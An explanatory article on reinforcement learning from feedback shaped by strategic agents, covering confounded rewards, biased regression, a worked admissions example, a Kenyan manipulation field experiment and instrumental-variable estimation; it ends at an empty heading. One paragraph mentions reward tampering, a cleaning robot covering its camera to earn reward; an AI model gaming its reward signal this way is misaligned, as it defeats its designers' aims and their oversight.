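# Reinforcement learning from feedback that strategic agents manipulate: confounded rewards and policy transfer

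## The principal, the agents and the feedback they shape

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner takes actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In the textbook version, the learner's environment may be random, but it has no interests. Learning is harder when the information comes from people, firms or software that stand to gain or lose by the learner's decisions. For example, a university that publishes its admission criteria soon receives applications tailored to them. It still wants to know who will do well, but test scores now reflect a mix of ability, coaching, effort and family background, and the university cannot see how much each contributed.

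Economists call the decision-maker in this position the principal, and the parties who respond to it agents. Two papers give the main mathematical treatment of whether a principal can learn to act well when agents shape the feedback it learns from, and whether what it learns from one group of agents carries over to another. *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry* (Yu, Yang and Fan, 2022) covers a principal who has only records of past interactions. *The Sample Complexity of Online Strategic Decision Making with Information Asymmetry* (Hu, Ai and colleagues, 2025) covers one who learns during the interactions.

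### Markov decision processes

Both groups start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated decision-making. At each step the decision-maker observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a new state. A reward function R gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and a transition function P gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the reward and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. An episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon, and then the process starts again.

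A policy is a rule that gives, for every state and step, an action or a probability for each action. The value of a policy at state s and step h is the reward it collects on average from that point to the end of the episode:

V(s, h) = E[ r(h) + r(h+1) + … + r(H) | state s at step h ]

The optimal policy is the one with the highest value from the starting state.

Suppose a university admits students in H rounds over the year, and let the state be the number of places still open. Admitting a decent applicant in round one brings an immediate reward, but it uses up a place that a better applicant might have filled in round five. A university that looked only at the immediate reward would fill its class too early. The value function also includes the later loss. If the university knew R and P, it could find the best policy by working backwards from the last round. In reinforcement learning it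 knows neither and has to estimate them from experience, and agents with their own interests can mislead it as it does so.

### Hidden actions and hidden types

In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) depends on what another (the agent) does, and the two want different things. The principal usually lacks two kinds of information.

The principal may not see what the agent does. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give a small numerical example that can be read as a story about a worker and an employer. The worker can do nothing at no cost, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a large effort at a cost of 2. Doing nothing earns the employer 0. Moderate effort earns 1 or 7 with equal probability, and large effort earns 7 with probability 5/6 and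 1 otherwise. An employer who sees a gain of 1 cannot tell which of the two efforts produced it, and so can only pay by results.

Suppose the employer pays 1 for the middling result and 3 for the best one. The worker chooses moderate effort, which nets 1 on average, over large effort, which nets 2/3, and the employer is left with 2. If the employer instead pays nothing for the middling result and 3 for the best, the worker is indifferent between the two efforts. By the usual convention, the worker breaks the tie in the employer's favour, and the employer ends up with 3.5. The agent's best response is the choice that maximises its payoff given what the principal has done. The principal cannot dictate this choice but can influence it, here by changing the payments.

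Some of the agent's characteristics, such as ability, health or taste, may also be known only to the agent. These make up the agent's private type, and economists call the problems they cause adverse selection. Most research on contracts treats hidden actions and hidden types separately, according to *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021); the classic exception is a 1982 paper by Roger Myerson. In *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022), which restates Myerson's model, the principal announces a scheme, the agent's type is drawn at random, the agent reports a type (truthfully or not), the principal carries out its part of the scheme, and the agent acts. The distribution of types and both sides' payoff functions are public knowledge. When the sets of types and actions are finite, finding the principal's best scheme is a linear programme, which a computer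 can solve quickly.

The principal is worse off in the reinforcement-learning version. Agents do not report their types, and the principal does not know how types are distributed among the agents who generate its data. It has to learn from that data how its rewards depend on what it observes.

### One step of the interaction

Yu and colleagues call their model the strategic MDP, and Hu and colleagues call theirs the online strategic interaction model. In both, a new agent arrives at every step, so the principal faces H agents in turn during an episode. For example, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, imagine a university that decides on applicants one after another through the year. A single step runs as follows.

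1. The principal observes the state s and takes an action a. The university's action is an assessment rule, meaning the weights it puts on test scores, school grades and so on when it predicts how an applicant would do.
2. An agent arrives, and chance draws the agent's private type t from a population. An applicant's type includes the scores they would get without studying, how efficiently they turn study into marks, and background factors such as support at home.
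3. The agent chooses a hidden action b, the one that maximises the agent's own payoff given s, a and t. Here b is studying, or a test preparation course.
4. The principal receives feedback e, which depends on everything so far. For the university this is the applicant's test scores and grades. Since b follows from s, a and t, one can leave it out and write the distribution of feedback as F(e | s, a, t).
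5. The principal receives a reward r = R∗(s, a, e) + ξ. The function R∗ is what it wants to learn, and ξ is noise that it never sees separately. The reward might be the student's eventual college grade average.
6. The state moves on, with probabilities P∗ that depend on s, a and e, and the next agent arrives.

Harris and colleagues give the third step a form simple enough to solve by hand. In the case of a single test score, an applicant who does no work scores z, each unit of effort adds w points, and effort b lowers the applicant's utility by b²/2. If the university gives the score a weight of a, the applicant picks b to maximise a(z + wb) − b²/2. This gives b = aw, and the university sees a score of e = z + aw². With a weight of 1, an applicant with z = 5 and w = 1 scores 6. An applicant with z = 2 and w = 2, who started lower and studied twice as hard, also scores 6, so the university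 can't tell the two apart by their scores. If the weight doubles, they score 7 and 10.

| Quantity | In the admissions case | Does the principal see it? | Does the agent know it when acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s | Places still open | Yes | Yes |
| Principal's action a | Assessment rule | Yes | Yes |
| Private type t | Baseline score, efficiency of study, background | No | Yes |
| Hidden action b | Studying | No | Yes, the agent chooses it |
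| Feedback e | Test scores and grades | Yes | Not yet |
| Reward r | College grade average | Yes | Not yet |
| Noise ξ | Whatever else affects college results | Only as part of r | No |

The agent's type affects both feedback and reward. A student who has had little support at home may score lower on the test, and may also do worse at college for reasons the test does not measure. Yu and colleagues define a confounder as a variable that causes both of two others, so the type confounds feedback and reward. It also confounds feedback and the next state, because they let the type affect the transition. Feedback therefore carries some information about ξ, so an ordinary regression of reward on feedback estimates R∗ incorrectly.

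Hu and colleagues let the type influence the reward through the noise as well as through the feedback. They argue that if it acted through the feedback alone, everything about a client or employee that affects a company's profit would have to pass through something the company measures, and measurements usually convey only a little about the type. This seems right for admissions, since few people think a test score captures everything about a student's background that bears on college.

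In their admissions example, Harris and colleagues assume that the university observes every applicant's outcome, whereas a real university never sees college grades from the applicants it rejects.

Yu and colleagues' main example is a company whose customers ignore its recommendations. The state is something like the inventory level, the action is the product the company recommends, and the type is the customer's taste. The customer buys whatever they like best, which may be a different product, and the company sees the purchase. The feedback is therefore the same as the agent's action (e = b), and only the customer's taste stays hidden. This still causes trouble because taste also affects profit in other ways, such as through the willingness to buy accessories, which Hu and colleagues mention. In a clinical trial even the action can stay hidden, because a patient may skip the assigned treatment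 and report having taken it.

Hu and colleagues add the example of a chief executive. Shareholders decide whether to replace the executive and what to pay (a), taking the share price (s) into account. The executive is either diligent or lazy (t) and puts in effort (b) accordingly. Shareholders see only how the company is running (e). Their returns depend on this, the share price, the salary and staff morale, which is unmeasured and included in ξ.

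### The assumptions behind the model

Agents are myopic, meaning that each one maximises its payoff from the current step and ignores later ones. This assumption does little harm when each agent appears only once, as most applicants do. But a customer who returns every month might well hold off today to get a better offer next time, and agents who plan ahead like this require different methods.

Types are independent from one step to the next, and independent of all states and actions up to and including the principal's current action. Yu and colleagues point out that a single agent can satisfy this assumption if each step brings out a different side of them, as when a manager tests leadership in one round of a job interview and technical ability in another. That works only if the two abilities are unrelated, which seems optimistic. The assumption can also fail without anyone planning ahead.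 A university that announces a heavy weight on mathematics will probably attract more mathematicians, which makes the distribution of types depend on the action. The chief executive example also fits the assumption poorly, because an executive who keeps the job is as diligent or as lazy next year as this year, and whether they keep it depends on what the shareholders have seen so far.

The principal commits to a policy first, and the agents respond knowing what it is. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. A myopic agent needs to know only the principal's current action, which for the applicant is this year's assessment rule.

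The model also assumes that the noise in the reward depends on the agent's type and on chance, but not on the agent's effort. Harris and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Shavit and colleagues, in which agents can change their unmeasured attributes. They suggest that the earlier model may suit car insurance, where a driver can respond to the pricing by driving more carefully in ways the insurer does not record, and that theirs suits admissions, where a student can hardly change their family's circumstances. This assumption is another reason to doubt the chief executive example. If higher pay leads to more effort, and more effort lifts morale, then the noise depends on the principal's action. The example fits the model only if morale depends on what sort of person the executive is, regardless of salary.

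### From strategic classification to the strategic MDP

The idea that people respond to how they are measured is old. In economic policy it is known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Computer scientists first met the problem in spam filtering and intrusion detection, where early work, from 2004, treated it as a zero-sum contest. That model fits admissions poorly, because a good student and a good college both gain from a match.

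*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) formulated the problem in the way that later work adopted. In its example, the number of books in a household correlates with success at school. An admissions office could use that number until parents found out and bought cheap books to raise it. In the game, Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may then alter his features at a cost that both players know. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a contestant who would otherwise be rejected will alter his features if he can gain acceptance at a cost of less than 2. Jury can allow for this in advance. If a book costs 0.1 on that scale, a family will buy up to 19 of them to get in, so a school that wants families who started with at least 50 should require 69. The game has no hidden type, and the calculation works because everyone faces the same known cost.

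*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers cases beyond deliberate gaming. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Each choice of model parameters θ produces its own data distribution, D(θ), and a model should perform well on the distribution it produces. The usual practice is to retrain whenever the data shift. Under suitable conditions this converges to a stable point, where retraining changes nothing, but a stable point need not be the best one. In one example, the outcome is a coin flip whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a true effect of 0.3 and a feedback strength of 0.1, ordinary learning that ignored the feedback would give a coefficient of 0.3, retraining converges to about 0.33, and the best achievable coefficient is 0.375.

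Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, but the more general framework needs additional assumptions. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes the data change smoothly, whereas other models in the area start from the agents' utility functions. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem could be recast as reinforcement learning, but they chose not to do this because it would lose much of the structure that makes the problem tractable.

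Harris and colleagues returned to individual agents who have reasons for what they do, and added a hidden type that affects both features and outcomes. They also noticed that the principal's changing assessment rules could help to separate the features' effect on outcomes from the type's. Their rules are linear, and what the university does with one applicant does not alter its situation when the next one applies.

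The strategic MDP of Yu and colleagues removes both limits. Actions affect later steps through the state, and the reward and transition functions can come from much broader families than linear ones. The principal works from a fixed set of past records and wants a policy for a target population of agents, which may differ from the source population that produced the records. The paper lists the online version as future work.

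Hu and colleagues took that up three years later. A principal that learns while acting changes its policy in response to earlier results, so its observations are no longer independent draws from one distribution, and the earlier paper's statistical arguments no longer apply. Hu and colleagues also generalize the transitions by letting the next state follow any distribution that depends on s, a and e. Yu and colleagues had modelled it as a function of s, a and e plus a disturbance made up of an effect of the type and Gaussian noise of known size. Hu and colleagues present the move from one population to another as also new, which is only partly fair because Yu and colleagues already had separate source and target populations. Their results do, however, include a separate term for the mismatch between the two populations.

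## How hidden types bias the reward noise

Regression goes wrong in the strategic MDP because of a property of the noise ξ in r = R∗(s, a, e) + ξ. Yu and colleagues split that noise into two parts:

ξ = f(t) + ε

The term f(t) is the effect of the agent's type on the reward that does not pass through the feedback, and ε is random noise, independent of everything else. For a university, f(t) might be the effect of a student's home life on college grades, and ε might be the effect of catching the flu before final exams.

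Across the whole population the noise averages to zero. This is only bookkeeping, as Hu and colleagues explain. If the average were 3, one could add 3 to R∗ and subtract 3 from ξ, and every reward would stay the same. Since the type is independent of s and a, the average is still zero for someone who knows only those two:

E[ξ | s, a] = E[f(t)] = 0

Feedback changes this, because some types are more likely than others to produce a given test score. By Bayes' rule, the probability of type t after feedback e is proportional to p(t) × F(e | s, a, t), where p(t) is the type's share of the population. The average noise for someone who has seen the feedback is therefore

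E[ξ | s, a, e] = Σ f(t) × p(t | s, a, e)

with the sum running over all types. This is zero if every type produces the same feedback, or if the type has no effect on the reward outside the feedback. Otherwise it is usually positive for some values of e and negative for others. Economists call noise that is correlated with the type in this way endogenous.

This bias can arise even when agents don't manipulate the feedback. A university whose applicants never prepared for its test would have the same problem, as long as their unprepared scores were related to their background. The agents' response to the principal is useful because it lets the principal use its own actions as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in the feedback that is unrelated to the type.

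### Why more data does not help

Least squares picks the function R that makes the average of (r − R(s, a, e))² as small as possible. With unlimited data and a flexible enough family of functions, the winner is the average reward at each combination of state, action and feedback:

E[r | s, a, e] = R∗(s, a, e) + E[ξ | s, a, e]

The second term is the bias. More records bring the estimate closer to this sum but don't separate its two terms. Yu and colleagues warn that in the worst case the resulting error stays above a fixed constant, causing the principal a considerable loss.

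They also describe the shortcut of treating the feedback as part of the state and running a standard method that first estimates the model and then plans with it. Such methods often use maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the recorded data most probable. When the noise is Gaussian, this amounts to least squares and has the same bias.

Estimates of the transitions are biased in the same way. If G∗ is the function of s, a and e in Yu and colleagues' transition model, a regression of the next state on (s, a, e) returns G∗ plus the average effect of the type given the feedback. Suppose that, at the company whose customers choose their own products, people who like photography buy a camera and then several lenses. A regression of the remaining stock on purchases will attribute the drop in lens stock to the camera purchases. If the company then persuades people with no interest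 in photography to buy cameras, it will wrongly expect to run out of lenses.

Hu and colleagues don't assume that transitions split into a function plus noise, so they work with any function g of the next state, such as that state's value. The average of g in the data differs from its average under the true transition function P∗ when s, a and e are given, but the two agree when only s and a are given. An error in estimating the transitions can do more damage than an error in the reward, because the principal uses the transitions to work out the value of every earlier step.

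### A worked example

Suppose the university tosses a coin to decide whether to ignore a single test (a = 0) or count it (a = 1). Applicants come in two equally common types, t = +1 and t = −1. Those with t = +1 went to schools that drill pupils for the test, which adds a point to their score but leaves them badly prepared for college in other ways. Scores and college results are measured relative to some average, so they can be negative.

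An applicant chooses effort b to maximise k·a·b − b²/2, where k is how strongly the applicant responds to the incentive. The best choice is b = k·a. Let k = 1 for everyone, so that b = a: applicants study when the test counts and otherwise don't. The score and the college result are

e = a + t

r = e − 2t

The true reward function is R∗ = e, so one more point on the test, from whatever source, is worth one point at college. The noise is ξ = −2t. There is no state and no ε, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

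Given the action alone, the noise is +2 or −2 with equal chance and averages to zero. But a university that knows both a and e can work out the type exactly, since t = e − a. The average noise is then −2(e − a), and the average reward is

E[r | a, e] = e − 2(e − a) = 2a − e

The regression therefore implies that the university loses a point at college for each extra point on the test, when it actually gains one. The table shows the four possible cases, each with probability 1/4, and the predictions of three models.

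| Action a | Type t | Feedback e | Noise ξ | Reward r | True function: e | Regression on a and e: 2a − e | Regression on e alone: 0.8 − 0.6e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | +2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0 | +1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | +1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 |

The wrong model, 2a − e, has a squared error of 0, while the true function has an average squared error of 4. Testing on unseen records would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong model would have the lower error on those too. A larger sample would not help either, because once three of the four cases have appeared, linear regression gives 2a − e, and more records will not change the result.

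The last column shows the result when the university leaves its own action out of the regression. The slope of reward r on feedback e is their covariance divided by the variance of e. The variance of e is 0.25 from the action plus 1 from the type, or 1.25. The covariance of r and e is 1.25 − 2 = −0.75. The slope is therefore −0.75/1.25 = −0.6, while the true effect is 1.

This −0.6 is a weighted average of two slopes. The slope is −1 among applicants who faced the same rule, whose scores differ only because of type, and +1 between the two rules, whose average scores differ only because of studying. The average is closer to −1 because scores have a variance of 1 within each rule and only 0.25 between rules.

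The size and direction of the bias depend on how strongly the type affects the reward. If drilled applicants lost half a point at college instead of two (r = e − 0.5t), the regression on a and e would give the score a slope of 0.5, which has the right sign but is half the correct size. If they lost exactly one point, the score would seem to have no effect. If drilling helped at college in unmeasured ways, the regression would overstate the score's value.

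### When the wrong model still picks the right action

The regression on a and e gives the wrong reward model, but it still leads the university to the right decision, which is to count the test. Under a = 0, the average score is 0, so the model predicts an average reward of 2·0 − 0 = 0. Under a = 1, the average score is 1, so it predicts 2·1 − 1 = 1. Both predictions match the true averages.

This holds beyond the example because the bias averages to zero over the feedback that each action produces. A model with the right average reward for every (s, a, e) therefore also has the right average for every (s, a), and the same goes for transitions. A principal who will face the same population that produced the data could ignore the feedback and learn which actions yield high rewards. Hu and colleagues likewise note that without a change of population, their model reduces to ordinary reinforcement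 learning with a single learner. The considerable loss that Yu and colleagues warn of is a real danger in their setting largely because they want a policy for a different population, where the errors need not cancel.

The cancellation depends on including the action a in the regression, so a principal can go wrong by acting on correct knowledge of the reward. In the example, R∗ depends on the score alone. A university that knew this might reasonably leave a out, and would estimate the reward as 0.8 − 0.6e. The average score is 0 when the university ignores the test and 1 when it counts it, so it would predict rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. It would choose to ignore the test and lose a full point per applicant. This decision is worse than the one it would make with a in the regression, even though the slope of −0.6 is closer to the truth than −1.

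Even the regression that includes the action can mislead a principal who needs to know the effect of the feedback itself. Suppose the university counts the test and considers paying for a course that would raise every applicant's score by one point, at a cost of half a point per applicant. The course doesn't change applicants' types, so it would raise college results by one point, for a net gain of half a point. But the regression predicts that results will fall by one point, for a net loss of 1.5 points, so the university rejects the course.

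The formula 2a − e is still right for a university that only wants to predict how an applicant will do. If the test counts, an applicant who scores 0 will get 2 at college, and one who scores 2 will get 0. The mistake is to read this prediction as cause and effect. Even the prediction holds only as long as the university doesn't act on it. If the university began to favour low scorers, applicants would have a reason to score low, and the old records would no longer describe them.

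### Other ways for rewards to mislead a learner

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes noisy rewards, but with noise that is independent of the feedback. If a coin toss worth +2 or −2, independent of the type, replaced −2t in the example, the noise would be just as large. But the regression on a and e would then find the true slope of 1, with a typical error of about 2/√n after n records. That error is 0.1 after 400 records and 0.01 after 40,000. With the original noise, the error is 2 after 400 records and still 2 after 40,000.

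Another body of research studies adversarially corrupted rewards, where an opponent alters some of the rewards before they reach the learner. The guarantees usually depend on a limit to how much the opponent can change. If the total is fixed at 100 points, it averages 0.01 per record over 10,000 records, and its influence fades as the number of records grows. The learner can also look for rewards that don't fit the rest. Neither remedy works on endogenous noise. The type affects every record, so its influence does not fade, and in the example all rewards with the same a and e are identical, so there are no outliers to find. The recorded rewards are also the ones the students actually received.

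The strategic model is also easier than the adversarial one because endogenous noise must average to zero for every action. An adversary who could see the principal's actions might corrupt only the rewards of the best action, so any correction that relies on zero-mean noise would fail against such an adversary.

In reward tampering, the learner's own behaviour corrupts the reward signal. A cleaning robot that earns points when its camera shows no dirt might cover the camera, so that its reward no longer measures what the designers wanted. In the strategic MDP, the principal wants the reward it receives and does nothing to falsify it, but it misjudges where the reward came from. Securing the reward channel would not correct that mistake.

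### How much people differ: a field experiment in Kenya

The example gives everyone the same responsiveness, k = 1, but real people probably differ. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) gives each agent two hidden characteristics. The natural action is what the agent would do with no incentive to manipulate, and gaming ability is how far the agent moves from that action when given an incentive. In the admissions example, the natural action is t, the score without studying, and gaming ability is k.

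The best field evidence on gaming ability comes from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). The researchers built a smartphone app that imitated those of Kenya's digital lenders, which decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. Manipulation has been a problem for these lenders. In one case the paper cites, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day.

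The experiment recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones, and each week it set them a challenge. In control weeks participants had nothing to do, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Some rates were negative. In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to classify them as, say, high earners.

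Björkegren and colleagues used the random rates to estimate the cost of faking each behaviour. They assumed quadratic costs, as in the admissions example, so a person's response equals the payment divided by a cost parameter. They estimated this parameter at 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. Paying a typical participant one cent per text sent would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week, while paying one cent per outgoing call would produce about two extra calls.

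Participants also differed in gaming ability, and one at the 90th percentile found manipulation twice as easy as one at the 10th. Very little of this difference was visible from outside, as those who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation only 9% easier. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeated the estimation many times with just one randomly chosen week per person. The estimated difficulty of manipulating each behaviour barely changed (the correlation was above 0.99), but the effect of technical skill varied so much between repetitions that its sign was uncertain.

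Survey answers were a poor substitute for the experiment. Across seven behaviours that the decision rules used, the costs estimated from the experiment varied by a factor of about 100, while those that Björkegren and colleagues inferred from survey answers varied by a factor of about 1.5.

Differences in people's ability to game a decision rule can make the rule much less accurate if it ignores them. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, half the population found manipulation ten times as hard as the other half did. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining it on the new behaviour made it alternate between two bad versions. A rule that allowed for manipulation in advance had an error of 7.3 on the training data and 6.9 once people responded. Björkegren and colleagues chose these parameters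 to show how large the damage can be.

The effect was much smaller in the real experiment. The experiment compared a standard rule, fitted by a form of regression that keeps only a few features, with a robust rule that used the estimated costs to anticipate how people would respond. The error is the typical gap between what the app paid a participant and what it should have paid given that person's true characteristics. The standard rule's error was $3.78 when participants did not know the formula and $4.64, or 23% more, when they did. When participants knew the robust rule's formula, its error was $4.13, or 9.3% above the same $3.78.

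Participants who did not know the formula were bad at guessing it, and 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. When the app disclosed the formula, 75% of the estimated changes went in the direction the rule rewarded. In the strategic MDP, agents know the principal's action, so the model fits the disclosed rules much better than the secret ones.

Variation in gaming ability can shrink the bias in the reward function. In the admissions example, suppose half the applicants have k = 0 and half have k = 2, regardless of their type. When the test counts, scores are −1, 1 or 3. A score of 1 could come from a drilled applicant who did not study or from an undrilled one who studied hard, so it does not reveal the applicant's type. The average college result is 1 at every score, and the regression finds a slope of 0. The true effect is still 1, but the bias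 has halved because more of the variation in scores now comes from gaming ability, which is unrelated to the noise.

Gaming ability would also be a confounder if the applicants who respond most did worse at college for unmeasured reasons. For example, if those with k = 2 lost two extra points at college and those with k = 0 gained two, the slope would return to −1.

The Kenyan experiment shows that a hidden characteristic affects the feedback, but not whether it also affects the outcome in ways the feedback does not capture, so it does not settle which of these cases is more realistic. When Björkegren and colleagues built their rules, they allowed gaming ability to be related to the outcome only through self-reported technical skill, and treated the rest of the variation as random. Their outcomes were also traits such as income and intelligence, which a week of extra phone calls does not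 change, whereas studying for a test may well make someone a better student.

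## Using the principal's own actions as an instrument

Economists have a standard method for estimating an effect when a hidden variable influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. Harris and colleagues introduce it with the example of a researcher who finds that people who eat a lot of ice cream are more likely to get sunburned. Hot weather explains both, but the researcher has no record of the weather.

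Suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each participant and gives the winners vouchers for free ice cream, which serve as the instrument. Over the summer, people with vouchers eat ten more ice creams on average than people without, and they get sunburned just as often. Both groups have the same weather, so the extra ice cream has no effect on sunburn. The researcher estimates this effect by dividing the difference in sunburns by the difference in ice creams, which gives 0/10 = 0.

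An instrument must meet three conditions. Relevance requires that it shift the suspected cause, so vouchers would be useless if everyone threw them away. Exclusion requires that it affect the outcome only through that cause. A voucher redeemable only at a beach kiosk would fail, because it would also send people out into the sun. Independence requires that it be unrelated to the hidden variables. A researcher who handed out vouchers mainly on hot days would break this condition.

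The researcher can check relevance by counting ice creams. Exclusion and independence involve things nobody recorded, so the researcher has to argue for them from knowledge of how the vouchers worked and who received them.

### How the principal's action meets the conditions

In the strategic MDP, the principal's action corresponds to the voucher, the feedback to the ice cream, and the agent's private type to the weather. The principal cannot see the type, so the type distorts the feedback but not the action, and the action itself can be the instrument. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis that uses instruments to learn decision policies, notes that research on causality often assumes a hidden confounder that affects both the action and the outcome. In that case, the learner needs an instrument other than the action.

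Relevance holds if agents respond to the principal's actions and their response changes the feedback. Independence follows from the assumption that agents' types are independent of all current and past states and actions. The principal doesn't have to randomize its actions. Yu and colleagues let each action depend on everything the principal has seen so far, because a new agent's type is independent of what happened to earlier agents.

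Exclusion takes an unusual form here. The principal's action can affect the reward directly through R∗(s, a, e), so exclusion requires only that the action have no effect on the reward beyond those the model accounts for. For example, a company's profit from recommending a product might depend on the cost of advertising it. Both Yu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues therefore use the pair (s, a) as an instrument for all three inputs, (s, a, e). R∗ includes any direct effect of the action, and the remaining noise depends only on the type and on chance.

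These conditions lead to an equation that the true reward function satisfies. Since r = R∗(s, a, e) + ξ, the error of the true function is just the noise. Averaging over all agents who faced the same state and action gives

E[r − R∗(s, a, e) | s, a] = E[ξ | s, a] = 0

This is the conditional moment equation for rewards. It requires a function's error to average to zero at every combination of state and action. The true function satisfies this condition, but not the stricter one that least squares imposes, which requires the error to average to zero at every combination of state, action and feedback.

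Wrong functions can also satisfy the moment equation. The misleading regression 2a − e from the admissions example does so because, like the true function e, it gets the average result right under each action.

The university can rule out the misleading function because it knows that the college result depends on the score and not directly on the assessment rule. Average scores and average results are both 0 when a = 0 and both 1 when a = 1. If the university considers only functions of the form c + βe, the equation therefore gives c = 0 and c + β = 1, so β must be 1. If it also allows a direct effect, with functions of the form c + βe + δa, it learns only that c = 0 and β + δ = 1. Both the true function (β = 1, δ = 0) and the misleading one (β = −1, δ = 2) satisfy these conditions.

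Differences between states can help here. Suppose some applicants hear about the assessment rule only after they have sat the test. Their average score is 0 under either rule, so any difference in their average college results between the rules must be the direct effect δ. If there is no difference, δ is 0 and β is 1, provided that both effects are the same for these applicants as for everyone else.

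### The ratio in the admissions example

In the example, a coin toss decides whether the test counts, so half the applicants under each rule come from schools that drill pupils for it. The effects of drilling therefore cancel out when the university compares averages. Counting the test raises both the average score and the average college result by 1. Dividing the increase in college results by the increase in scores gives 1/1 = 1, the true effect. The two regressions in the previous section gave −1 and −0.6 on the same data.

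A university that knew this would pay for the course it wrongly rejected there.

The ratio's typical error after n records is about 4/√n. A regression's would be about 2/√n if the noise were the same size but unrelated to the type, so the university needs four times as many records to get the same precision from the ratio. But the ratio's error shrinks with more records, from 0.2 after 400 to 0.02 after 40,000, while the biased regression's error does not.

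The next table shows what happens when one condition fails and the other two hold.

| Case | Average score, a = 0 | Average score, a = 1 | Average result, a = 0 | Average result, a = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Applicants do not respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined |
| The rule has a direct effect d on results | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 + d | 1 + d |
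| The rule depends on the applicant's type | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If applicants never study, relevance fails and the ratio is undefined. With real data the university would probably still get a number, because one group would happen to contain a few more drilled applicants than the other. That number would be −1, the same answer the university got from ordinary regression. When nobody studies, every applicant's college result is exactly the negative of their score, so any chance difference in scores between the groups comes with an equal and opposite difference in results.

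Exclusion fails if, for example, the university puts students into advanced courses whenever it counts the test, and this changes their grades by d. The ratio then gives the combined effect, 1 + d. If the harder courses lower grades by one point, then d = −1 and the test score would seem to have no effect.

In the last row, the university counts the test for 75% of the drilled applicants and 25% of the others. It cannot see who was drilled, but an admissions officer might have a good idea of which schools drill their applicants. The average score now differs by 2 between the rules, so the instrument looks stronger than before, but the average results are equal, so the estimate is 0. If the officer had recorded each applicant's school and left part of the decision to chance, the university could still get the right answer by comparing applicants from the same school.

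For a single measure like this one, the estimate misses the true effect by

cov(a, ξ) / cov(a, e)

where cov is the covariance. The numerator is zero when the action is unrelated to the noise. If the denominator is close to zero, even a small accidental relation produces a large error. Economists call such an instrument weak, and the next section returns to this problem.

### Assessment rules with several measures

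Harris and colleagues extend this to a university that weighs several measures, such as test scores and high school grades. The action a is now a list of weights, and the university uses the weighted sum a · e to predict how well an applicant with measures e will do. The baseline scores z and the efforts b are also lists, and a matrix W converts effort into improvements, so e = z + Wb. W can differ between applicants and lets one activity improve several measures.

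With the same quadratic cost of effort as in the single-test case, the applicant's best choice is b = Wᵀa, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The measures then become e = z + WWᵀa. The college result is r = β · e + ξ, and the university wants to know β, the list of true effects.

Harris and colleagues estimate β by two-stage least squares, a common way to use instruments in regression. In their version it takes three steps.

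1. Regress the measures on the weights. The slopes form a matrix Ω, which estimates the average of WWᵀ and shows how much each weight moves each measure.
2. Regress the college results on the weights. The slopes form a list λ, which shows how much each weight moves the average result. Since the weights affect results only through the measures, λ estimates Ωβ.
3. Solve Ωβ = λ for β, which means multiplying λ by the inverse of Ω.

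With a single measure, the third step is a division that gives the ratio in the admissions example. Textbooks often describe a different second stage that regresses the outcome on the measures predicted by the first stage. The two versions give the same answer when there are as many weights as measures.

In the first section's example, increasing the weight on the test from 1 to 2 raised one applicant's score from 6 to 7 and another's from 6 to 10. If these two types are equally common, the average response is Ω = 2.5. If each point on the test truly adds 0.2 to college results, average results rise by λ = 0.5. The university can then recover the 0.2 by dividing λ by Ω, without finding out which applicants study more efficiently.

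With several measures, relevance requires the weights to move the measures in enough different directions for Ω to have an inverse. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) illustrates the problem in a related model without confounding. In its example, agents change only the first of three features. The principal can then learn the effect of that feature, but only the sum of the other two effects, so a large positive effect and an equally large negative one would look the same as two effects of zero.

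The university can apply the method to old records if its rules changed for reasons unrelated to the applicants. It can also vary the weights on purpose. Harris and colleagues prove that if the university draws each weight at random with variance σ², the error after T applicants is at most on the order of √m/(σ²√T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the number of measures.

They acknowledge that random rules may seem unfair, and suggest making small random changes to a reasonable rule instead. But smaller changes could require many more applicants. By their bound, a university that halves the variance of its weights needs four times as many for the same guarantee.

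### The admissions experiment

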